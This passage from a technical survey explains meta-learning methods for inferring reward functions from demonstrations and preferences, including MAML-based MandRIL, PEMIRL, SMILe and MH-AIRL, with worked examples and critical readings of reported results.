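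To find the value 0.2, MAML must compute how changing the starting point changes the result of the gradient step, which requires a second derivative. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that takes less computation because it leaves out the second derivative. In the example above, the approximation would settle at $x = 0.5$, with a summed loss of 0.1. This starting point is about halfway between the other two, but its loss is much closer to MAML's.

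### MandRIL, step by step

Xu and colleagues combined MAML with maximum-entropy IRL in an algorithm called MandRIL, short for Meta Reward and Intention Learning. For each task in a batch, it first counts how often the demonstrations visit each state and take each action there. It then finds the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward and computes how often that policy would make the same visits. As in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, the difference between the two gives the gradient:

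$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mu] - \mu_D\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ denotes the model's expected visits and $\mu_D$ the visits in the demonstrations. Because the reward is a neural network, a gradient step that lowers the reward for grass also lowers it for anything that looks similar.

That inner step produces an adapted reward. MandRIL solves for a new policy under it and compares this policy's visits with a second set of demonstrations of the same task, which the inner step did not use. A reward that merely memorised the first few paths will do badly here. The last stage carries the resulting error back through the inner step to the starting point:

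$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{test}}(\phi) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L^{\text{tr}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\phi L^{\text{test}}(\phi)$$

In the one-parameter example, the bracket equals 0.8 for the first task and 0.2 for the second, so the second task has less influence on the starting point. In IRL, the bracket must also include how expected visits change with the reward. Xu and colleagues' formula includes how visits to each state-action pair change with that pair's own reward, but it omits the effect of rewards elsewhere, even though a penalty in one cell can change the whole path.

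Counting the demonstrated visits is easy, but the expected visits depend on what the policy would do in every state. Xu and colleagues compute them by dynamic programming, which works through all the states and requires the probability of every outcome of every action. Each gradient step changes the reward and therefore the policy, so the expected visits have to be computed again. With one inner step, each task requires two of these computations per update, one before the step and one after. A batch of 16 tasks, the size Xu and colleagues used in their first experiment, requires 32. Dynamic programming is feasible on a grid of 400 cells with known rules of movement, but not for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown friction. Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work.

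### In what sense the starting point is a prior

Xu and colleagues describe the starting point as a prior over rewards, because a few gradient steps can reach only rewards near it. For quadratic losses, a small enough gradient step is exactly equivalent to minimising the loss plus a penalty for distance from the starting point. For example, one step of size 0.2 from $\theta$ on the loss $0.5x^2$ ends at $0.8\theta$, which minimises $0.5x^2 + 2(x-\theta)^2$. The same step on the other loss, $2(x-1)^2$, ends at the minimum of $2(x-1)^2 + 0.5(x-\theta)^2$. Gleave and Habryka's gridworld method also adds a penalty to each task's loss, for distance from a centre shared across tasks.

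However, the penalty is four times as strong in the first task as in the second, even though both start from the same $\theta$ and use the same step size. Its strength depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the task's loss, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian model would set it by how much the tasks differ. A second step weakens the penalty, by more than half in the first task. Xu and colleagues trained with one or three inner steps in SpriteWorld, the first of their two test settings, but performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps. The prior they ended up using was therefore looser than the one they had trained.

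Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation for deep networks. Adaptation also produces a single reward and doesn't indicate how many other rewards would fit the demonstrations equally well. For example, if a robot has seen one path to a cup, the adapted network doesn't show how confident the robot should be that the cup was the goal.

### Results on images and in simulated houses

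SpriteWorld tests whether a network can learn rewards directly from pixels. Each task places three StarCraft sprites, one goal and two obstacles, on random terrain. The penalty is 8 for entering an obstacle's cell, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The learner sees one or a few demonstrations in one arrangement and must then reach the goal when the same sprites are placed elsewhere, so remembering the path doesn't help. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,000 tasks and tested on 32.

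MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, on new combinations of familiar sprites and on sprites that never appeared in training. The strongest alternative, training a fresh network for each task, matched it at about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learners, which took the demonstrations as an extra input instead of adapting by gradient descent, fitted the demonstrated arrangement but failed on the new one. Pre-training on the average gradient of all the tasks and then fine-tuning did worse than no pre-training, a case of negative transfer.

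The second test used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. The robot had to either reach an object or place, or fetch an object and carry it somewhere else. The reward network received first-person views with an object label on every pixel. Meta-training used 1,004 tasks, and each new task came with 5 demonstrations. The table gives success rates on new tasks in the training houses and the overall rate in unseen houses.

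| Method | Fetch and carry | Navigation | Overall | Overall, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| IRL after average-gradient pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Meta-learning helped most with fetching, where it raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points over IRL from scratch. The gain in navigation was under 3 points. These gains are inconsistent with MandRIL's overall success rate of 77.3%, which is 12 points above IRL from scratch. Judging by the other rows of the table, about half of the test tasks were navigation, so MandRIL's overall rate should be about 72%. The separate rates are safer evidence than the total, and they suggest an overall gain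 closer to 6 points.

IRL from scratch did so well partly because it had plenty of images. Dynamic programming evaluates the reward everywhere in the house, so even with five demonstrations the network processed about 2,258 different views on average. The last row of the table shows that, as in the one-parameter example, the meta-learned starting point was a poor reward before it adapted. Average-gradient pre-training also failed here, although researchers disagree about whether meta-learning beats pre-training in general.

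### Where the context goes

MandRIL represents a task's context only implicitly, in the displacement $\phi_i - \theta$ from the shared parameters to the adapted ones. A person could describe a SpriteWorld task by naming the goal sprite, but the network has roughly 680,000 parameters, and the inner step may shift all of them. No single parameter stands for the goal, and no separate part of the network holds the penalty for obstacles that every task shares.

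A user therefore has no simple way to check what the network learned from a demonstration. If the expert happened to pass obstacles only on the left, the displacement may encode both the correct goal and an unwanted preference for the left, and the user cannot separate the two. Meta-training discourages such mistakes only to the extent that they hurt performance on held-out demonstrations from the training tasks.

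If the hot and cold kitchens in the stove example are separate tasks, nothing connects the temperature to the displacement. A warm stove is then a third task that needs its own demonstration, even if the robot has a thermometer.

### Adversarial versions for unknown dynamics

Adversarial IRL avoids dynamic programming, but differentiating through its many alternating updates of policy and classifier would be expensive. For their adversarial experiments, Gleave and Habryka used a simpler meta-learning rule called Reptile, which runs ordinary training on a task for several steps and then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result:

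$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \theta)$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, $\theta_i$ the parameters after training on task $i$, and $\beta$ the fraction of the distance to move. The rule needs no second derivatives, but it needs more than one training step per task. In the one-parameter example, Reptile settles at 0.8 with a single step, the same value as joint training, and at about 0.53 with ten steps.

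Gleave and Habryka meta-learned only the reward network. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, applied the same rule to both the policy and the classifier that contains the reward, so both start a new task from meta-learned parameters. They updated the classifier 50 times for each policy update, because a policy can learn little from a classifier that can't yet recognise the expert.

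Wang and colleagues applied meta-learning to lane changes in traffic, where the car chooses which gap to enter and whether to move now. They meta-trained on 3,000 simulator demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving with between 5 and 50 demonstrations. About 10 were enough for a high rate of successful lane changes. Adversarial IRL trained from scratch did worse, as did a model trained jointly on both styles and then fine-tuned. They also compared each method's distributions of speed and acceleration with the expert's. For maximum acceleration, the distance from the expert's distribution was 0.32 with meta-learning, 0.48 with joint pre-training and 0.83 from scratch.

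The result is more interesting because the test style was aggressive, which a blend of the conservative and neutral training styles would not be. But the experiment used only two training styles and one test style, and the demonstrators were programs, so it gives little evidence of how the method would handle the range of real drivers. Wang and colleagues also evaluated the adapted policies without training new ones on the adapted rewards. Their experiment therefore does not show whether the method avoids the problem Gleave and Habryka had found, in which a reward worked only with the policy trained alongside it.

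### Adapting a reward from preference queries

The same procedure works with comparisons, and learning from them does not require solving for a policy at every reward update. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses the Bradley-Terry loss in both parts of MAML. This loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the preferences recorded in the data. The reward model can therefore learn from stored pairs of clips, and reinforcement learning is needed only for the new task.

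On that task, the robot practises, the user answers some queries about its latest behaviour, and the reward model adapts. Each time new answers arrived, Hejna and Sadigh returned the model to the meta-learned parameters and adapted it again on all the answers so far. Continuing from the previously adapted parameters gave worse results in their simulated manipulation tasks, probably because MAML had prepared only the original starting point for fast adaptation.

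Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks, such as closing a window and opening a drawer. They compared it with PEBBLE, which learns each task without prior data and had needed 25,000 answers for the drawer. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's original number of answers, a robot trained on the meta-learned reward matched one trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button. The prior data came from 10 other tasks with 25 variations each. A program used the true rewards to answer 6,000 queries per variation, or 1.5 million in total. Hejna and Sadigh did not compare MAML with ordinary joint pre-training on the same answers, so the reduction in answers could come more from the prior data than from the way MAML uses it.

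People could answer the reduced number of queries. An experienced user taught four tasks in sessions of about 22 minutes to an hour, and could skip queries that were too hard. Under these conditions, PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window. It made some progress on closing a door, because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The meta-learned reward favoured grasping the handle first, as other tasks require, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case of pre-training restricting the reward too much. In a separate test with four users and 48 answers per policy, the method worked despite mistakes as long as at least about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

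Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real robot arm. When reaching for two unseen targets, the arm stopped on average 6.1 cm and 5.6 cm away with their meta-learned version, compared with 10.5 cm and 12.9 cm with PEBBLE. The meta-learned version's average errors were still more than twice the 2.5 cm limit they had set for success. They expected training from scratch to work better than adaptation when a new task differs greatly from the training tasks, but did not test this.

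A policy can also adapt to a new task from people's stated preferences, without an explicit reward model. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) meta-trained a policy, then chose the queries that would reveal the most about the new task, while allowing for mistaken answers. This may be enough to complete the task, but it does not produce a reward for training a different robot.

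### Languages and users as tasks

Researchers now apply the method to language models, which developers train on human preferences to improve their answers. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treat each language as a task, because some languages have far more preference data than others. One of their two methods meta-learns a reward model. The other applies MAML to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the preferences without a separate reward model.

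With 100 preferences in the new language, the meta-learned models beat models trained only on those 100 by up to 33.4% in win rate. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer scored higher than the original model's, according to another reward model trained on the full preference data. Win rate therefore doesn't directly measure what speakers of the language prefer.

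Lin and colleagues also trained a baseline jointly on the same data without the inner step, to isolate the contribution of meta-learning. The table gives win rates in French for the smaller model Gemma and the larger model BLOOM.

| Model and French preferences used | MAML with DPO | Joint training, then DPO | DPO on French only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (270 million parameters), 4,000 | 66.6% | 65.7% | 56.2% |
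| Gemma, 40,000 | 75.4% | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion parameters), 8,000 | 65.2% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| BLOOM, 40,000 | 71.4% | 73.7% | 67.4% |

Joint training overtook MAML on the larger model at 40,000 preferences, and did so in Catalan and Romanian too. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit of meta-training to fade at this point, since it had used fewer than 20,000 samples. That would explain a smaller lead over training on French alone, but not why joint training, which used the same prior data, did better than MAML. The figures are also somewhat erratic, as the small model trained on French alone did slightly worse with ten times as much French data.

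A model adapted to French about equally well whether it was meta-trained on Romance languages, on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese and three Indian languages. This may be because the starting point mostly captures what makes an answer good in any language, leaving little for the French data to change.

Lin and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model that is linear in fixed features, MAML adapts faster than joint training if two conditions hold. The inner step size must be small, and MAML's correction to the joint solution must point towards the plain average of the tasks' best parameters. The one-parameter example meets the second condition because MAML moves the start down from 0.8, towards the average of 0.5. If the correction points the other way, the theorem does not show that MAML adapts faster.

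Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user of a language model as a task. A user's reward is a weighted sum of base reward functions shared by all users, and the inner step changes only the weights. Their experiments used two base functions, so two numbers represented everything specific to a user. The outer loop trained the initial weights and the base functions, with more emphasis on users whose loss stayed high after adaptation.

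They tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations from 1,287 users with about six conversations each, and held out half of the users from training. For these new users, the adapted reward predicted the preferred answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single reward shared by everyone. Accuracy rose to 65.2% when a newer pre-trained model replaced the older one that supplied the input features. On a second dataset, in which 40 people compared summaries of Reddit posts, the adapted reward beat the shared one by 1.2 points with the older features and 100 training pairs per user. These gains are small, though most of the other personalised methods gained even less.

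Cai and colleagues also removed parts of their method to measure what each contributed. Without meta-learning, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. In another test, they replaced the weighted sum with a single network and let the inner step change all of its parameters, as in the original MAML. Accuracy was then 63.8%, slightly below that of the shared reward. Adapting two weights therefore worked better than adapting a whole network with only a handful of comparisons per user.

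## Inferring a hidden context variable from a demonstration

A learner can also adapt to a new task without changing any of its parameters. A neural network called the encoder reads a demonstration and outputs a short code $m$, the latent context variable. The reward network takes $m$ as input alongside the state and action. The encoder produces $m$ in a single pass, whereas gradient-based methods need further training steps for each new task. The hard part is meta-training, when the encoder has to learn which differences between demonstrations are due to the task.

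### Two goals at the end of a corridor

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction, with goal A to the left and goal B to the right, and people want each goal equally often. People walk down the corridor the same way whichever goal they want, so a demonstration that stops before the junction is equally likely under either goal. Bayes' rule, which EM also uses to assign demonstrations to groups, therefore leaves the probability of each goal at 0.5. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. Now suppose the person turns left. People occasionally take a wrong turn, so a left turn has a likelihood of 0.9 if the goal is A and 0.1 if it is B. The probability of A rises to 0.9, and the probability of B falls to 0.1.

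An encoder has to approximate this calculation without being given the goals, their frequencies or their likelihoods, so it must learn them from the training demonstrations.

### A policy that ignores its code

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) learned such codes for policies before anyone applied the idea to rewards in this form. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier, like adversarial IRL, but doesn't produce a reward function. InfoGAIL gives the policy a code as an extra input and keeps the code fixed throughout each episode.

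A policy that receives the code as an input can ignore it and still produce behaviour that resembles the demonstrations overall. Li and colleagues therefore added a term for the mutual information between the code and the trajectory, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the corridor, learning the goal for certain would provide one bit of information. Seeing which way the person turns provides about 0.53 bits, and watching them walk towards the junction provides none.

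An exact calculation would require the true probability of each code given a trajectory, so Li and colleagues trained another network, $Q$, to estimate it. They then maximised a quantity that can never exceed the mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\;\leq\; I(c;\tau)$$

Here $c$ is the code and $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about it before seeing the trajectory. $H(c)$ is constant because InfoGAIL assumes the user already knows how common each code is. The policy scores well if $Q$ can infer the code from the policy's behaviour. To save computing time, Li and colleagues apply $Q$ to single steps instead of whole trajectories.

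In the first InfoGAIL experiment, a point moved around a plane in one of three roughly circular patterns, and the demonstrations had no labels. With three possible codes, InfoGAIL reproduced each pattern separately. The same policy without the mutual-information term also moved in circles but did not separate the patterns. Li and colleagues noted that the data do not determine which code goes with which pattern.

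### How PEMIRL learns the reward

Yu and colleagues' method, PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), makes the reward function depend on the context variable $m$. It trains an encoder $q_\psi(m|\tau)$, a reward $f_\theta(s,a,m)$ and a policy $\pi_\omega(a|s,m)$ together. Unlike InfoGAIL, it doesn't require the user to know how common each task is.

The method has two requirements. The reward for each code should make the expert's trajectories for that code probable, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and the encoder should agree with the probabilities of the codes that this reward implies. Subject to both, PEMIRL maximises the mutual information between codes and trajectories. If the requirements and the mutual information have equal weight, the objective becomes

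$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau|m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau|m)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p(m),\;\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau|m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m|\tau)\big]$$

In the first term, $p_E$ is the distribution of the expert's trajectories and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the reward implies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between them and is zero when they are the same. The second term is the average log probability that the encoder gives to a code after seeing a trajectory generated from that code's reward. If the reward ignores the code in the corridor example, the encoder can do no better than giving each code a probability of 0.5, and the average is −0.69. If the reward sends the robot the correct way 90% of the time, the average rises to −0.33. The true probability of each code given a trajectory is hard to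 compute, but it cancels out when the mutual information and the encoder's requirement are added.

At the start of each training round, PEMIRL's encoder turns a batch of demonstrations into codes, so the method doesn't need the distribution of tasks in advance. The policy then acts in a simulator with each code held fixed for an episode, and the encoder learns to recover the codes from the resulting trajectories. To make the codes easier to recover, training also raises the reward on trajectories that reveal their code better than other trajectories with the same code do.

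The rest of the round is adversarial IRL with the code as an extra input. The expert's steps come from a second batch of demonstrations, each with its own inferred code. Yu and colleagues split $f$ into a state reward and a correction for future value, as Fu and colleagues had done, and made both parts depend on $m$. They also initialised the encoder by imitation learning, so it could tell tasks apart to some extent before adversarial training began.

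For a new task, the learner passes one demonstration to the encoder, draws a single code $\hat m$ from the encoder's output, and trains a policy on $f_\theta(s,a,\hat m)$. Drawing only one code discards the encoder's uncertainty. If a demonstration stops in the corridor and the encoder correctly gives each goal a probability of 0.5, half of the draws produce a robot that goes to the wrong goal. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method would instead average the two rewards. The encoder may also get the probabilities wrong, because it is trained on complete episodes and not on demonstrations that stop early.

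### The need for a predictable environment

The second term of the objective requires trajectories from $p_\theta(\tau|m)$, the distribution that the reward implies. PEMIRL uses the policy's trajectories instead. Yu and colleagues justify this by proving that the two distributions are the same if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the current reward.

In a random environment, the policy's trajectories don't follow $p_\theta$, the distribution in PEMIRL's objective. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance. The formula for $p_\theta$ multiplies each outcome's chance by the exponential of its reward, so it gives the better outcome a probability of 88%. In the real environment, that outcome happens half the time whatever the policy does. Even in a deterministic environment, the trajectories match $p_\theta$ only approximately during training,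 because the policy takes a limited number of training steps before the reward changes again.

Yu and colleagues tested a mild violation of the assumption by adding random movement with a standard deviation of 1 cm to a maze measuring 60 by 100 cm. A policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −17.39, compared with −30.58 for a policy that imitated the demonstrations. The method still works with a small amount of noise, at least in this maze, but the result is weak evidence about environments where chance determines the outcome of important actions.

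### Results with one demonstration

The main experiments used four simulated problems. In Point-Maze, a point has to get round a barrier to a goal. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forwards or backwards. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a goal, and in Sawyer Pusher, another arm pushes a mug to a goal. Yu and colleagues used 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each problem except Ant, which had only two tasks in total. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true rewards. Yu and colleagues don't report the number of training demonstrations, so it is impossible to count how many the method used before it was given a single demonstration at test time.

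The table gives average returns over five runs, where higher is better. "Imitation with a code" combines an encoder with a policy trained to copy the expert. The InfoGAIL version adds a classifier to that design. Adversarial IRL pools all the demonstrations and has no code.

| Method | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
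| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| InfoGAIL version | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Imitation with a code | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Adversarial IRL, no code | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random actions | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

A code clearly helps, since adversarial IRL without one does worst among the trained methods on every problem. But these results don't show that learning a reward helps in general. The InfoGAIL version doesn't learn a reward, and it does about as well as PEMIRL on every problem except Sweeper, where PEMIRL has a clear lead.

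The stronger evidence comes from changing the environment after the demonstration. Yu and colleagues moved the maze's barrier to the other side and disabled the ant's front legs, as Fu and colleagues had done for a single task. In the changed maze, all the copied policies scored between −28 and −30, while a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.04 and the expert scored −5.37. With the disabled ant, a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 152.62, compared with 331.17 for the expert and −27.86 for the best copied policy. Training on the InfoGAIL version's classifier output failed in both environments, as did training on the reward from adversarial IRL without a code.

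These new policies succeeded without the policy that had trained alongside the reward. Gleave and Habryka had found that retraining often fails in their mountain-car problem, so PEMIRL's rewards were more useful on their own, at least in these two environments. Retraining still took a lot of simulation, with 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million with the damaged ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million for training on the true reward. The user supplies only one demonstration, but retraining also requires a simulator of the new environment or a robot that can practise for that long.

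Yu and colleagues tested their method in the changed maze without the mutual-information term. The score fell from −14.13 to −39.24, which is worse than imitation. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper questioned whether the term was necessary, reasonably arguing that training would already push the classifier to use the code, because using it makes the classifier harder to fool. In practice, that pressure alone did not keep the code in use.

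Yu and colleagues also varied the length of the code. They describe the maze's true context as three-dimensional, but a code of one number scored best (−10.58), followed by three numbers (−14.13) and five (−15.41). The method doesn't seem sensitive to this choice. All three scores are worse than the −9.04 in the main experiment, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why.

The same reviewer objected that the test goals are probably close to some of the 100 training goals, and that Ant requires no generalisation because it has only two tasks. The published experiments answer neither objection. The reviewer also considered the baselines poorly equipped for the changed environments. A second reviewer explained that all the training tasks had the same dynamics and layout, so a copied policy could not learn how to adapt when a wall moves. The experiments therefore show that a reward can transfer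 where these copied policies fail, but a policy trained with walls in many positions might have done much better.

### SMILe and demonstrations grouped by task

Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, independently combined adversarial IRL with a code inferred from demonstrations. Their encoder can take several demonstrations of a task, in any order, and combine them into one code. They train the encoder as part of the classifier because the classifier receives steps from both the expert and the policy, which gives it more information to learn from. The policy receives the finished code and must learn to use it.

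Unlike PEMIRL, SMILe needs demonstrations grouped by task. The grouping lets the classifier compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's on the same task. The classifier could then easily detect a policy that ignored the code, which may be why SMILe works without a mutual-information term. SMILe also reuses the policy's past trajectories in training, so it needs fewer new ones from the simulator.

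In one experiment, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run at the speed shown in the demonstrations. There were 31 training speeds, from 0 to 3 at intervals of 0.1, and each test speed was halfway between two of them. With four demonstrations per training speed (124 in total), SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for copying the expert's actions. With 64 per speed (1,984 in total), the errors fell to 0.10 and 0.47. A variant of SMILe given the expert's states but not the actions did about equally well.

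Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore had good evidence that adversarial training uses demonstrations better than copying does. The experiment is weaker evidence about new contexts, because a learner that ran at exactly the nearest training speed would have an error of only 0.05, half of SMILe's best result. The figures could have come from a code that doesn't represent the speeds in between. One NeurIPS reviewer of *SMILe* (2019) asked for tests outside the range of the training tasks, and another wanted a comparison with other meta-IRL methods.

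Another experiment varied the physics of a simulated walker across 50 training tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each. The goal stayed the same, so the code had to convey how the body moved. From one demonstration, SMILe closed 71% of the performance gap between a policy trained only on the standard walker and experts trained separately on each version. The copied policy did worse than the one trained on the standard walker.

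This partly supports the second reviewer's point about PEMIRL, because a policy can learn to cope with different dynamics if they vary during training. But the demonstration here came from the altered walker itself. In PEMIRL's maze, the barrier moved after the demonstration, so no code inferred from that demonstration could contain the barrier's new position.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues also built a task in which one demonstration is not enough. An ant sees two lists of four numbers and has to walk to one of two places, according to a hidden rule that separates the lists. Each demonstration shows the right answer for only one pair, so the encoder has to combine up to eight of them to work out the rule. After training on 1,024 demonstrations, SMILe succeeded 68% of the time, while copying succeeded 50% of the time, no better than chance. SMILe therefore combined some evidence, though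 68% is not high for a choice between two places.

Despite its name, SMILe is closer to imitation learning than PEMIRL is. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that the defining feature of maximum-entropy IRL is matching the expert's states and actions, and that recovering the reward is secondary. They evaluated only the policies, so their results don't show whether a robot with a different body could learn from SMILe's reward.

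### Adding skills for longer tasks

A single code for the whole episode doesn't capture how a long task divides into stages. *InfoGAIL*'s codes distinguish whole trajectories produced by different demonstrators, whereas *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) uses codes to learn multi-stage policies from unsegmented demonstrations. *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to rewards. It infers the current sub-task from the trajectory so far and uses it as an input to the reward.

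*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of code. Its method, MH-AIRL, uses a task code that stays fixed throughout the episode and a skill code that can change at every step. A high-level policy chooses the skill from the state, the previous skill and the task code, and a low-level policy then chooses the action. Demonstrations of different tasks can train the same skill, so each task should need fewer demonstrations.

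The demonstrations include neither the task code nor the skill codes, so MH-AIRL uses a version of the EM procedure with these codes in place of group membership. One information term links the task code to the whole trajectory, and another links each skill to the trajectory up to that point. Chen and colleagues describe the complexity of having five networks as the method's main limitation. They had to find by trial how many updates to give each network per round.

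MH-AIRL was tested on three walking robots and a simulated kitchen. Each of the 24 kitchen tasks requires a specific sequence of four actions, such as moving the kettle or opening the microwave, and the demonstrations came from people. MH-AIRL outperformed PEMIRL and SMILe on all four problems, with the largest gains on the ant robot and the kitchen. Removing the task code from MH-AIRL reduced its kitchen score from 353 to 84, while the expert scored 400. Without the code, the learner could learn only an average policy for all the sequences.

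In the comparison with PEMIRL and SMILe, the policies received the code of each test task directly. The results therefore measure how well each method performs when given the task's code, not how well it infers the task from a demonstration.

The skills were easy to interpret in simple cases. On the cheetah, which had to speed up, stop and speed up again, MH-AIRL used one skill for accelerating and another for slowing down. In a separate experiment, it learned four skills from demonstrations of 100 goals, each moving a point in a different direction. Chen and colleagues then used these skills as a starting point in new mazes, and ordinary reinforcement learning progressed much faster. Earlier multi-task policies do not transfer as a whole to tasks outside the training distribution, and they regard reusing skills as a way around this limitation. The new mazes came with their own rewards, so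 this method transferred the movements but not the learned reward.

All four methods in the table below need a simulator (or a robot that can practise) during training, because the policy has to generate trajectories for the classifier.

| Method | Training demonstrations | How common each code is | Input for a new task | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | Unlabelled | User specifies it | A code | Policy |
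| PEMIRL | Unlabelled | Method estimates it | One demonstration | Reward and policy |
| SMILe | Grouped by task | Follows from the groups | One or more demonstrations | Policy |
| MH-AIRL | Unlabelled | User specifies it | A task code | Policy made up of skills |

### What the code does not determine

The values of a code learned from unlabelled demonstrations are arbitrary. If goal A has code 0 and goal B has code 1, swapping the two numbers in every network leaves PEMIRL's objective unchanged. This is harmless when the encoder supplies the code, because the encoder and the reward use the same convention. It matters more for MH-AIRL, where Chen and colleagues supply the true task variable at test time. In the cheetah task, the variable that sets the target speed follows a bell curve centred on zero, so a learner that reversed the sign of every code would fit the unlabelled demonstrations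 equally well but run at the wrong speeds. The good test results suggest that the codes did match the true variables, but nothing in the objective requires them to.

A code also doesn't identify what differs between two tasks. Suppose the encoder gives one code to demonstrations from a cold kitchen and another to those from a hot one. If the cook in the hot kitchen also carried a full cup each time, the code could stand for the heat, the cup or both. The mutual-information term doesn't help choose between these, because all three make the two sets of demonstrations equally easy to tell apart. The code is more compact than MandRIL's adapted parameters, but its effect on the reward is still spread through a network.

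The encoder also cannot flag an unfamiliar task unless the designer adds a way to do so. In the corridor example, suppose someone turns back and heads for a third goal, and this path has a likelihood of 0.001 under goal A and 0.0001 under goal B. Both goals explain the path badly, but Bayes' rule still gives A a probability of 91% because it compares only A and B. A learned encoder with a continuous code might produce an unfamiliar value instead, but the reward network has not been trained on such values.

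Values between familiar codes are not necessarily safe either. Suppose a robot moves along a line, with a goal at position 0 when $m=0$ and at position 10 when $m=1$. Two reward functions that fit both tasks perfectly are

$$f_1(s,m)=-\,|s-10m| \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(s,m)=-(1-m)\,|s|-m\,|s-10|$$

Both rewards give a penalty equal to the distance from the correct goal when $m$ is 0 or 1. At $m=0.5$, the first reward sends the robot to position 5, while the second gives −5 everywhere between the two goals. More data from the two training tasks would not help distinguish the two rewards. Demonstrations from tasks with goals in between would distinguish them, which is why PEMIRL's 100 training goals matter as much as its one test demonstration.

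## Sharing features across tasks and people

A context code can affect every part of a reward network. Another design keeps the task-specific parts in a small final layer, called a head. One large shared network turns each input into a short list of features, and each task has its own head, which computes that task's output from the features. Data from all the tasks train the shared network, but each head learns only from its own task.

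### One network with many heads

Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, tested this design on agents that learn from cluttered images. A driving agent's camera records clouds, trees and the colour of other cars along with their positions. Networks that learn to compress and reconstruct such images, with no information about tasks, try to represent all of it. Yamada and colleagues instead let earlier tasks determine what to keep, by minimising a total error:

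$$\min_{\phi,\,h_1,\dots,h_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i\big(h_i(\phi(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\phi(x)$ its features, $h_i$ the head for task $i$, and $L_i$ the error on that task's data. They compared four kinds of head. The first copied the actions in demonstrations, the second learned a policy from stored rewards, the third predicted future reward, and the fourth placed images close together if they led to similar rewards.

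Yamada and colleagues tested the task-trained features on new tasks in four simulated settings, including a walking robot with random videos playing behind it and a city with traffic. New policies learned up to twice as efficiently with these features as with features learned without task information. The researchers also trained small networks to identify the background video from the features alone. The networks did this perfectly with the features learned without task information, but not with the task-trained features, which gave better predictions of the robot's joint positions.

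Heads that predicted future reward sometimes transferred less well than heads that learned a policy. Yamada and colleagues explain that a network can often predict reward without representing everything that matters for the task. They used the features in new policies and did not learn a reward function. As a baseline for their own method, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues later adapted the design to reward learning and trained up to 50 reward heads on preference queries.

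### Fitting a new head

For a new task, the learner discards the old heads, keeps the shared network and trains a new head. It can either freeze the shared network or fine-tune it along with the new head.

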